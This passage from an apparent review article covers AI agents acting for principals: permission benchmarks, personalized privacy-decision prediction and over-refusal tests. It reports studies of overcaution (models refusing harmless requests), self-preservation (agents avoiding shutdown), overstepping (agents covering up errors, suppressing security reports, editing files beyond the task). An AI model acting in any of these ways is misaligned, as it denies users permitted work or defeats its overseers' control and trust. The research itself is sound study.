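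Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model to give away too much of its principal's money, but the evidence for this is weak. If a stranger rejects the model's offer of £8, the principal loses the £2 she would have kept, so the rejection doesn't protect her. Participants may just have felt that turning down a machine is less rude than turning down a person.

The study collected ratings of behavior in artificial games, in only two Western countries. Niszczota and Antoniou note that an earlier experiment on actual behavior found the opposite pattern, with people rejecting generous offers from an AI less often. Participants also didn't know what the principal had told the model to do, so a £6–£4 split could have been the principal's instruction or the model's own idea. The ratings therefore apply to a language model in the role of acting for someone, and don't measure whether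 it served that person well.

### Permission that depends on the records

Since NormBank, researchers have increasingly tested whether agents find and use the relevant facts while doing a job. Some benchmarks provide the context with the request. Others make the agent look for it, or test how the agent handles delegated authority. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) simulates companies with working email, finance, identity and customer record systems. Each task has a suspicious version, which the agent should not carry out as asked, and a legitimate version, which it should complete.

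In one pair of scenarios, a supervisor in accounts payable asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. Her standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's files lowers it to 50,000. The request is the same in both versions, and the right answer depends on when the notice takes effect. It is already in force in the suspicious version but takes effect later in the legitimate one.

The benchmark has 188 such pairs, and in at least 115 of them the user's messages are identical. A filter that read only those messages and gave identical messages the same verdict would fail all 115, so it could get at most 73 pairs right, or 39 percent.

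Knowing the supervisor's role doesn't show whether the payment is legitimate either, because she holds the same job in both versions. In some other tasks, the only evidence for a claim in the illegitimate version comes from the person making the request, such as a screenshot or a forwarded email, while in the legitimate version the company's own system confirms the claim. A role-conditioned filter that accepted any claimed role or approval would be easy to fool.

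A program checks what the agent did in the simulated systems and computes three scores. Safety is the share of pairs in which the agent takes no prohibited action in the suspicious version. Completion is the share in which it completes the legitimate twin without doing anything prohibited. Paired success is the share in which it does both. An agent that refused everything would score 100 percent on safety and zero on paired success.

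Zhao and Lin tested 12 models in November 2026, running each task three times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Safety | Legitimate twins completed | Paired success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 99.1% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 99.1% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 4 | 98.2% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 90.1% |
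| GPT 6 Luna | 86.1% | 76.7% | 64.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 83.2% | 95.7% | 79.3% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 62.7% | 90.6% | 56.3% |

The two safest models left 12 to 16 percent of the legitimate tasks unfinished. Gemini 4 was almost as safe and left only 6 percent unfinished, so a safe agent doesn't have to leave that many undone. GPT 6 Luna was less safe than Gemini 4 and left more legitimate tasks unfinished.

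Not every unfinished task is a false block. Before the benchmark was final, reviewers examined 53 cases in which GPT 6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 failed a legitimate twin. They attributed 35 to faults in the tasks, such as an approval limit that the agent couldn't look up, and 15 to excessive caution. Zhao and Lin then repaired the faulty tasks, but some of the remaining failures may have causes other than caution.

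The scores also leave out 174 legitimate runs in which the agent asked the user to verify something and the benchmark had no answer ready. That is reasonable, but it means the scores don't include the burden that questions place on the user. Counting these runs as failures would lower a model's paired success by up to 7.7 points.

A follow-up with six models and 28 tasks changed only the facts that determined permission. The models completed about 90 percent of the authorized tasks and took the prohibited action in about 4 percent of the unauthorized ones, so they were clearly responding to the records. Zhao and Lin then removed the evidence that determined permission. On the 27 tasks that allowed this comparison, the models took the restricted action in 10.3 percent of runs, compared with 3.5 percent when the records showed they had no permission.

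Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions that the models took without evidence. In one, the agent needed a running total of the personal records that the company had sent abroad, but part of the total was missing. The models exported the data anyway in 26 of 36 runs. On the other 23 tasks, the difference in results between missing and contrary evidence was small enough to be due to chance. Missing records therefore seem most dangerous when the agent has to add up or check a complete list, because the remaining records can look complete.

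The companies are invented, and Claude-based agents drafted the tasks, although two security experts checked the correct answers. The scoring program misjudged 18 of 284 deliberately difficult test cases, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

The benchmark treats every legitimate task as one that the company wants done. In the payment example, the agent succeeds if it approves an authorized payment of 86,400. A real finance director might prefer to hold that payment for a week because cash is short. The approval limit only determines whether the supervisor may make the payment, so the agent can't use it to tell whether the company would rather wait.

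### When a role permits too much

Professional roles allow some conduct that would be wrong for other people. Lawyers take their client's side, and doctors ask intrusive questions and act for their patients, sometimes to other people's disadvantage. Asscher and Musolesi (2026) point out in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* that a single general-purpose model now translates, writes code, and gives legal and medical advice. It therefore has to combine the norms of several professions with those of ordinary life.

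People disagree about whether professional or general ethics should take priority when the two conflict. Asscher and Musolesi quote the translation scholar Andrew Chesterman, who held that professional ethics must give way to general ethics because a profession is only one part of society. The medical ethicist Benjamin Freedman wrote that professional morality ranks professional values higher. Others think the two should not differ, because professional duties should come from the same moral concerns as everyone else's.

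A role-conditioned norm model acquires some answer to this question from its training data, whether or not its designer chose one. Asscher and Musolesi propose testing a model's priorities with a series of slightly different cases. Suppose a lawyer's agent learns something in confidence and must decide whether to keep it secret. In the first case the client once stole from an employer, in the second he plans to steal again, and in the third he has sold his neighbor a car with faulty brakes. The point at which the model stops keeping the secret would show how it weighs confidentiality against preventing harm.

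If the labels mainly record what people in a role usually do, the model may approve too much. NormBank's "expected" label covers both highly likely conduct and conduct that duty requires. If salespeople usually push an expensive warranty that customers don't need, the model could approve a salesperson's agent doing the same, even though being common in the role doesn't make the practice fair to customers.

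An agent can also cause harm by being too loyal to its principal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, studied agents that break ethical limits to be useful. In their loyalty scenarios, an agent can serve a particular user's immediate goals at the expense of wider safety. The harmful options include disabling warnings to cover up an error, hiding a cyberattack by stopping security reports, and referring patients for overpriced surgery. In a second set of scenarios, on self-preservation, the agent tries to avoid being shut down.

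Wang and colleagues describe the faulty agent as choosing the action that maximizes

U(a) − λ × V(a).

The agent scores each action as U(a) − λV(a), where U(a) is how useful the action is for the task, V(a) is 1 if the action crosses an ethical limit and 0 otherwise, and λ is the agent's internal penalty for crossing it. Suppose covering up an error has a usefulness of 0.9 and reporting it has a usefulness of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.3, the cover-up scores 0.6 and the agent chooses it. With a penalty of 0.6, the cover-up scores 0.3 and the agent reports the error. But a more useful cover-up could still outscore reporting, even with the larger penalty. With a proper limit, the agent rules out forbidden actions before comparing the rest, so it can't choose one however useful it is to the principal.

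In a test of this, a language model wrote dilemmas about coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, with supporting evidence such as logs and emails. It also listed possible actions, half acceptable and half harmful. The tested agent chose actions step by step while another model simulated the results. Most of the ten agent models had misalignment rates above 65 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate exceeded 98 percent.

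These rates are much higher than DeputyBench's, and they almost certainly exaggerate how often agents would do this at work. The program rewrote each story until the conflict was sharp enough, so the scenarios are extreme by design. The action lists also make harmful choices easy. A single harmful action meets the paper's definition of toxic proactivity, so an agent picking at random would meet it in seven out of eight three-step runs. The headline rates also combine loyalty with self-preservation. The experiment shows that models can put usefulness ahead of ethical limits when a story sets the two against each other, but it is weak evidence about how agents behave when a designer tells them to be loyal.

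The examples also show that "be loyal" is an incomplete instruction. An agent that hides an engineer's mistake is loyal to the engineer but disloyal to the company that employs him. The agent's designer first has to decide who the principal is and what that principal may ask for.

### What a principal may do and what she wants

Knowing a principal's role helps in judging what someone in that role may do. It can also suggest what she wants, but only as a guess based on what is typical of the group. For example, a café owner probably wants to save money on coffee because most café owners do.

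Suppose Priya and Tom run cafés on the same street, and each has an agent that proposes switching to a cheaper coffee supplier. A perfect role-conditioned filter approves both proposals because café owners may change suppliers. Tom is delighted, but Priya buys from a farm her cousin manages and would never switch. Approving her agent's proposal is therefore a false pass, even though the filter is right that she may switch.

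A model that knew about the cousin might be right about Priya. In principle, enough detail would make a role description fit only one person. If each new fact halved the number of people it could describe, 33 facts would identify one person among eight billion. But NormBank has fewer than three conditions per norm, and annotators could only label a situation unique to Priya by guessing what she would want. With that much detail, the useful information is about Priya herself, so the designer is doing personalization.

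NormBank labels an action "okay" when a role allows it but doesn't require it. People in the same role are most free to differ on these actions, so a role-conditioned model may be better used as a filter that prompts the agent to consult the principal's own preferences before acting. For Priya, the agent would check her past orders or ask her once about the supplier.

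## User studies that predict one person's permission decisions

Priya's agent could ask her fewer questions if it could predict her answers. Researchers have tested whether a model can predict a particular person's decisions from a short statement of her preferences or a few of her past decisions. The most direct tests are about permission to use personal data, because the person deciding is also the person whose data would be used. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) argues that general privacy norms miss differences between users, so an agent can't make personalized decisions from norms alone. Two other studies measured how often a model wrongly predicts individual people's decisions.

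### Phone permissions and the majority

For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), Groschupp, Lain and colleagues asked 307 smartphone users in the United States and the United Kingdom to imagine setting up an automated permission assistant. Each wrote a privacy statement by answering four questions about topics such as how comfortable they were sharing information and whom they trusted. They then decided whether well-known apps could use their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. The researchers analyzed 14,682 of these decisions, covering 111 different requests.

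Eighty-four requests named only the app and what it wanted to use. The other 27 described a situation, and the researchers sorted them into three groups.

| Group | What puts a request in it | Example | Expected answer | Participants who denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential (6) | The user wants to do something that is impossible without it | WhatsApp requests the camera for a video call | Allow | 8% |
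| Sensitive (6) | It has no apparent benefit, or is unrelated to what the user or app is doing | Spotify requests the user's location while they browse for music | Deny | 55% |
| Discretionary (15) | Everything else | Tinder requests the user's contacts so that it can hide their profile from people they know | None | 54% |

Six language models decided on the same requests without a privacy statement. They matched the majority of participants on 75 to 86 percent of the requests, and GPT-4.1 matched most often. All six models allowed every essential request. The majority allowed two of the six sensitive requests, including one from Airbnb for the user's current location during a search for a trip three months away. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all six sensitive requests, as the researchers thought they should, so they matched the majority on only four.

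The models matched individuals' decisions much less often than the majority's. Groschupp and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3, which had matched the majority on 80 and 84 percent of requests but matched only 66 and 67 percent of individual decisions. Denying every request would have matched 56 percent. For one participant, Mistral matched just 27 percent of decisions.

People differed too much for one set of answers to suit them all. More than three-quarters of participants agreed on only 4 of the 15 discretionary requests and 38 of the 84 requests without a scenario.

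### Whom the privacy statements helped

Adding each participant's privacy statement to the prompt raised GPT-4o's agreement with individual decisions from 66 to 70 percent and Mistral's from 67 to 70 percent. The effect varied widely between participants, with agreement rising by as much as 55 percentage points for some and falling by as much as 33 for others. After personalization, Mistral's lowest agreement with any participant was 17 percent.

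The researchers read the statements of the ten people who gained the most and the ten who lost the most. Those who gained had often written something firm, such as "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs", and then acted on it. Those who lost had either written a firm statement and done the opposite, or written a balanced one and made mixed decisions. Twenty statements are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense. A statement helps if it is true and the person's choices differ from what the model would have predicted without it.

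Asking for more detail doesn't solve this. Longer statements were only weakly correlated with better predictions (0.18), and it made no clear difference whether people filled in a form or talked to a chatbot. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to turn people's privacy preferences into rules, which struggled mainly because users had low privacy awareness and it was hard to write scenarios whose risks they could understand.

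Personalization mostly made the models more cautious. It reduced the share of all decisions in which GPT-4o allowed something the participant denied from 16 to 10 percent. The opposite error, denying something the participant allowed, rose from 17 to 19 percent. But on sensitive requests, personalization raised the rate at which Mistral allowed what the participant had denied from 4 to 9 percent. Very permissive statements sometimes led a model to allow access that it would otherwise have refused.

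Imitating the participants more accurately would not have fixed this, because they themselves allowed 45 percent of the sensitive requests.

### First choice, considered choice and interest

Whether perfect copying would be a success depends on what the model is supposed to predict. It could be a person's first choice, which is what she picks when the request appears. It could also be her considered choice, which is what she would pick after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them, or her interest, which is what would be good for her whether or not she would choose it.

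To gather some evidence on considered choices, Groschupp and colleagues showed participants the personalized GPT-4o's decisions and its reasons. In 611 cases, the model had denied something the participant allowed, or the reverse. Participants now preferred the model's decision in 49 percent of these cases, rejected it in 42 percent and were unsure about the rest. They accepted about 60 percent of the decisions that were stricter than their own, but only 27 percent of the more permissive ones.

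The same model therefore gets very different scores depending on the target:

| Requests | Matches first choice | Matches considered choice (estimate) | Matches the researchers' expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 71% | 87% | |
| Discretionary | 66% | 80% | |
| Essential | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Sensitive | 55% | 79% | 87% |

The estimates in the middle column count a disagreement as a success if the participant later sided with the model. For requests without a scenario, the model disagreed with participants 29 percent of the time. Participants sided with the model in 55 percent of the disagreements in the sample they reviewed, which adds 16 points to the original 71 percent. Groschupp and colleagues put the model's overall success at 79 to 99 percent, but the lower figure comes from participants' feedback and the higher one from the researchers' own judgment of the right answer.

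The feedback may also reflect how persuasive the model was. Participants read its reasons but no opposing argument, so Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate good decisions from convincing explanations. A follow-up could give half the participants an equally well-written case for the opposite decision. If just as many of them switched, the 49 percent would be weak evidence of what people want on reflection.

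A person's considered choice still seems the best target for her personal agent. First choices include slips and misunderstandings, and participants here made about 50 decisions in one sitting. A standard based on her interest lets a designer overrule her for her own good, which is the usual worry about fiduciary duties. But a model's guess that she would agree with its reasons is no substitute for letting her read them. If the agent expects to depart from her usual choices, it can show her the reason first and let her decide.

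### Deciding the confident cases and asking about the rest

Groschupp and colleagues also tested a version of the two-threshold rule for when to ask that uses the model's confidence instead of predicted public approval. Confidence here is the probability the model assigned to the word "allow" or "deny". The system acts on an "allow" only if the confidence is at least t_allow, and on a "deny" only if it is at least t_deny. Otherwise, it asks the user. Separate thresholds make sense because a user can reverse a wrong denial by granting access later, but she can't get back data that an app has already copied.

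With t_allow at 100 percent and t_deny at 50 percent, the personalized GPT-4o decided 64.3 percent of the requests by itself and never allowed anything the participant had denied. According to the paper's other figures, the model answered "deny" to about 65 percent of all requests, almost exactly the share it decided alone. The 100 percent threshold for allowing therefore sent nearly every approval to the user, which left the model little chance to allow a request wrongly.

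For every 1,000 requests, this rule would deny about 643 and ask the user about the other 357. The user would have allowed about 190 of the denied requests. The automatic decisions were 70.4 percent accurate, the same as when the model decided every request, so this setting prevented the model from allowing unwanted access but did not make its remaining decisions more reliable. The user might accept many of the 190 denials after an explanation, but a filter that blocks silently gives none. Lowering the threshold for allowing requests would reduce the number of questions but let through some unwanted access.

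GPT-4o without a privacy statement was more confident when more participants agreed with its answer (a correlation of 0.51). Its confidence scores can therefore help to find requests that divide people, but not those on which a client differs from nearly everyone else. The personalized version did match individuals more often when its confidence was higher. GPT-4.1's confidence had no relationship with agreement among participants, and GPT-5 didn't supply the probabilities, so a designer can't assume that a rule tuned on one model will work on another.

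### Learning from past decisions and from similar people

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicted a person's decisions from her history rather than her description of herself. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a future personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with tools for travel, banking, shopping and other purposes. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

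The prediction system has two parts. The first is a language model, o3-mini, prompted with a person's age range, education, sex, experience with AI, attitude to privacy and past decisions. It predicts whether the person would share the data and gives a confidence level for each prediction.

The second part is collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products that similar customers chose. The program represents each user and each data request as a vector, or list of numbers, which it learns from everyone's recorded decisions. To predict whether user *u* would grant request *r*, it takes the dot product of their vectors:

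score(u, r) = u · r = Σₖ uₖrₖ.

If a user's vector is (0.9, −0.4) and a request's vector is (0.8, 0.5), the score is 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. The program predicts "share" if the score is above a threshold. It adjusts the numbers in the vectors until users who make similar decisions have similar vectors, and nobody decides what each number represents.

Collaborative filtering can't predict decisions about a kind of data it has no records for, but a language model can still use the data's description. Wu and colleagues combined the two by adding the filter's predictions to the language model's prompt as recommendations. They included only the most reliable predictions, which covered 35 percent of requests, because including all of them made the results worse.

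The language model alone was right 84.4 percent of the time, collaborative filtering alone 83.3 percent and the combination 85.1 percent. Most of the benefit came from the person's own history:

| Past queries from this person | Accuracy of the combined system |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% |
| 2–8 | about 82% |
| 3–12 | about 84% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% |

A query here is a task, such as retrieving last year's tax details, that could involve several decisions about data. The ranges overlap because some participants had answered more queries than others.

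About 69 percent of the recorded decisions were to share, so a program that always shared would have beaten the system when it had no history. With a few past queries, the system did better than that program would have. An agent might therefore learn a useful amount about its client's privacy choices in the first few days.

Past decisions were less useful in the phone study. When Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight of each participant's decisions as well as the privacy statement, agreement fell by about one point and the model became more cautious. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues tested only decisions to share "always" or "never". On average, participants chose "always" for 34 percent of requests and "never" for 11 percent, so more than half of their answers left the decision open for next time. Excluding those answers probably made people look more predictable than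 they are.

The system also did badly on some of the data an agent most needs. It correctly predicted all decisions about fitness goals but only 59 percent of those about payment details. When participants had agreed to share payment details, it wrongly predicted a refusal 87.5 percent of the time, so a shopping agent with this filter would often stop at the checkout.

The system's accuracy also varied between people. It predicted every decision correctly for 13 percent of users, but only 49 percent of decisions for one user who shared freely for travel, health and smart home tasks and refused for finance, shopping and social ones. Collaborative filtering gave worse recommendations for the least predictable users, and the language model tended to follow recommendations even when they were wrong. Other users' decisions are therefore little help in predicting the decisions of someone who resembles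 few of them.

With a strict confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but the system decided only 25.9 percent of requests, and the user would have to answer the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds for each user or area of life, which would let an agent be freer with a client's music preferences than with her bank details.

Newer models still seem to need a person's own past decisions to predict new ones well. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine models descriptions of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The descriptions included experience with AI, privacy attitudes and, where available, demographics, but no earlier answers to the questions about sharing data. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4 percent of the answers correctly. Most questions had four or five possible answers,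 so this figure can't be compared with accuracy on a choice between allowing and denying. Larger models and longer reasoning barely helped. People's stated privacy attitudes were often not the best predictor, because they differed from what people chose.

### How close these choices are to real ones

Almost all of these decisions were hypothetical, so they didn't actually give an app someone's photos or let an agent send someone's tax number to a stranger. Participants may have been more careful than usual because they were concentrating, or less careful because nothing was at stake.

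Groschupp and colleagues partly checked whether study choices match real ones by asking participants with Android phones which permissions they had granted on them. Participants had chosen "allow" in the study for 77 percent of 472 granted permissions. This is encouraging, but the check covered only granted permissions, so it doesn't show whether people who chose "deny" would refuse in real life.

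Participants in both main studies came from an online research panel in one or two English-speaking countries. Privacy decisions are also fairly easy to predict, because similar requests recur and the answer is usually yes or no. A decision like putting savings into a five-year deposit may arise only once, and a client's past choices about sharing her location would not help predict it.

### Approvals that don't express a preference

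An agent that learns from its client's decisions also needs those decisions to reflect what the client wants. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with a wider range of actions. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

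One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the actions that a model referred to them. A third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked them about the extra actions, they approved 67 percent, compared with 40 percent in the first group. Overall, the third group blocked 40 percent of the extra actions, while the first blocked 60 percent and the second blocked 54 percent.

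Approving an extra action isn't necessarily a mistake. Yan distinguishes what the task authorized from what the participant wanted, and some travelers would be glad to have a lounge pass. But participants' wishes weren't very stable. In the group that decided every action, outcomes matched the preferences participants had stated minutes earlier only about 75 percent of the time.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in their work, and then surveyed 115. These agents request permission to change files or run commands, so a wrong approval can do real damage.

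Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 48 percent believed they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees blamed the number of requests and others deadlines. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference. They cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of requests. A model that always predicted approval would match 93 percent of those decisions but miss every refusal.

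Respondents were more consistent about the kinds of access they would accept. Nearly all (98 percent) were more willing to grant read permission than other kinds, while 62 percent would never give an agent sensitive data and 56 percent would never give it full control of the machine. About two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. A designer could ask about limits like these during setup, when the user isn't in a hurry. These answers are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and people who care strongly about permissions may have been more likely to respond.

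Even a deliberate approval may not cover everything the agent does with it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. The agent had permission to edit those files, but the interviewee had not wanted the edits. After another interviewee refused several requests while debugging, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. A refusal can mean "don't run this command" or "don't solve the problem this way", and a model trained only on a record of allowed and denied commands can't distinguish the two. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

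## Refusal tests and deployed systems that block harmless requests

A filter's refusal can be as hard to interpret as a user's, because a filter may block a harmless request for at least three reasons. The request may be unconventional, its wording may resemble something dangerous, or the filter may lack a fact that makes the request legitimate. The remedy depends on the cause, and only misreading the wording is clearly a failure to predict what most people think.

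### Three causes of a false block

Suppose three adults in a committed relationship ask their agent to book a hall for a ceremony, and most people in their country disapprove of such relationships. A filter that blocks the booking has predicted the majority's view correctly. Its error counts toward d, the share of actions on which the majority is wrong for this principal, so a more accurate norm model would still block the booking.

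A programmer's agent proposes to "kill the process on port 8080". Nearly everyone who knows that a process is a running program would accept this, but a filter may block it because of the word "kill". That is a prediction error, so it counts as part of e. Prediction can also fail on odd requests, as when Delphi labeled putting ketchup on a salad as wrong, although hardly anyone thinks it is.

A security consultant's agent proposes to try 500 leaked passwords on a company's payroll server, and the filter blocks it. The company hired her to do this, but the filter receives only the agent's proposal. Most people who read only the proposal would also object, and most would change their minds after reading the contract. The norm model may therefore have correctly predicted how most people would judge the text it received, in which case the filter needs access to the contract rather than a model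 trained on more labels.

### How the tests work

Most of the evidence on excessive refusal comes from chat models that decline requests themselves, without a separate filter. The effect on the user is much the same as when a filter blocks the request.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions of ten types that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, including figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about historical events. It also contains 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The unsafe questions are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. The researchers read every response and recorded whether the model answered, refused or partly refused.

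| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Meta's original instructions | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 without them | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Mistral 7B without safety instructions had a low refusal rate, but it answered even the most dangerous questions, so the low rate doesn't show that it could tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. Most of GPT-4's full refusals were responses to questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

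Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to certain words. Some of Llama 2's answers suggest a further problem. When asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, it declined to explain how to kill anyone "whether in a video game or in real life", even though that answer distinguished the game from real life.

Newer models soon answered nearly all of these questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, used models to write harder ones. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each as five requests that sounded alarming but should be safe. One example asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe, and the researchers kept those that a majority accepted. To reconsider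 a rejected request, they had an unmoderated model answer it and the three judges assess the answer instead.

This produced 80,000 requests, of which Claude 2.1 refused 73 percent. Users would have met refusals far less often, because the researchers designed these requests to provoke them. Models refuse very few requests in random samples of ordinary ones.

OR-Bench counts a request as safe if a majority of three language models judge it safe, so the test may leave out harmless requests that models tend to find improper. Compared with expert labels, the three models wrongly rejected 4 percent of safe requests. A filter built on a similar model would probably block those requests too. Replacing the models with crowd workers would not have been a simple fix, because the workers judged less accurately, often because they lacked specialist knowledge.

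### Results from 2025 and 2026

Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that rejected more harmful requests also rejected more safe ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). This suggests that a developer has to accept false blocks as the price of safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relationship between the two kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

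| Model | Safe requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two papers measured safety differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues counted how often a model rejected a harmful request, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted how often its answer was harmful. A model that responds to a hateful question with a sensible correction is safe by the second measure but not by the first. The papers also tested different sets of models. Even so, Qwen's results show that a small model can have low rates of both errors on this test, so at least some false blocks are avoidable.

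Refusals of harmless requests affect some groups more than others. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 12 percent of those about Latino people. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that a response might seem discriminatory. Hardly anyone would object to that message, so the refusal was a failure to predict what most people would accept. Such failures mainly affect the people the safety training was supposed to protect.

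Most of those models are small and well behind the current frontier. For newer models, the main evidence is the developers' own tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model". But on cybersecurity cases in the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The security consultant might therefore be worse off with the newer model, even if most users get fewer refusals.

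A low refusal rate on single questions also doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish a long job. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested conversations of several turns as well as single prompts. In one conversation, the model follows a language learner's earlier instructions but then refuses a harmless one. The learner can rephrase the request, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a client's files may leave them split between two places.

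Researchers can also look for false refusals by giving the same request to models from several companies, as *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) did with difficult scenarios. If most models answer and one refuses, a person can check whether the refusal was justified. In that study, OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive requests outright more often than the other models, while Claude models usually gave some explanation. This method misses false refusals that all the models share.

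### When the norm model refuses to judge

A norm filter built on a language model can also fail because the model won't give a verdict. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) tested how models judge rules of thumb about everyday conduct. Llama 3.1 405B declined to assess the statement "It's normal for married couples to have sexual relations." That opinion is very conventional, so the topic must have caused the refusal.

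*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models with assigned personas on three tasks. The models refused 14.7 percent of the time when judging offensiveness, 5.6 percent when judging politeness, and 1.4 percent when judging whether one sentence follows from another. On offensiveness, refusal rates ranged from zero to 87 percent across models. Judging offensiveness is close to what a norm model does, so a designer has to decide what the filter should do when the model refuses to judge. If the filter blocks the action, every such refusal on a legitimate request becomes a false block. Sending those cases to the client seems better, provided there aren't too many.

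### Requests that are only unconventional

No published test seems to isolate requests that are merely unconventional. XSTest and OR-Bench use requests that resemble dangerous ones, and whether a request in DeputyBench is legitimate depends on facts in company records. A model could do well on all three and still block an unconventional request like the three-person ceremony.

Pattison's *Blind Refusal* (2026) is probably the closest test of refusals. It studied requests for help getting around rules that didn't deserve obedience because the authority behind them was illegitimate, the rules themselves were unjust or absurd, or the case justified an exception. Eighteen model configurations refused 75.4 percent of these requests. The models engaged with the reason for disregarding the rule in 57.5 percent of cases but generally still declined to help, so their refusals can't all come from failing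 to notice that reason.

These requests always involve evading a rule, though, unlike a ceremony or an odd purchase. Most people might be glad to see someone get around an absurd rule, so a refusal in this test may go against majority opinion. The filter, in contrast, blocks the ceremony because it follows majority opinion.

Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi, a norm model, on five scenes that psychologists had written to be disgusting but harmless, such as a family cooking and eating its dog after a car has killed it. Delphi classified all five as wrong. In the original study, in the United States and Brazil, people whose ethics centered on harm and autonomy were unlikely to condemn such scenes, while people who cared more about community or divinity often did. Delphi's judgments might therefore match majority opinion in some populations and not in others. Five scenes are also far too few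 to measure how often a filter blocks odd but harmless requests.

A better test could borrow XSTest's paired design. One request in a pair might be for funeral invitations that ask guests to wear black, and the other for invitations that ask them to dress as clowns. The wording and the risk are almost the same. Researchers would survey people to confirm that most disapprove of the clowns, and have a lawyer check that both versions of each request are legal. If a filter blocked 2 percent of the ordinary requests and 9 percent of the odd ones, unconventionality would account for the difference of seven percentage points.

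### Defaults that providers relaxed or promised to relax

Meta loosened a default for Llama 2 when it stopped recommending the model's original safety instructions, after criticism in an early draft of the XSTest paper and elsewhere. On the XSTest questions, removing those instructions cut full refusals from 38 to 14 percent. Anyone who followed the new recommendation benefited, without having to prove anything about themselves.

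OpenAI's plan to allow adult fiction in ChatGPT has gone less smoothly. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, he acknowledged that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and announced "erotica for verified adults" from December. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he presented the change as a way to "treat adult users like adults". NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* quotes him as also saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

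OpenAI said it imposed the restrictions because some users were vulnerable, and it proposed verifying ages as the remedy. By its own account, then, the false blocks came mainly from missing facts about the user, although the remark about moral police suggests that OpenAI had been enforcing a convention.

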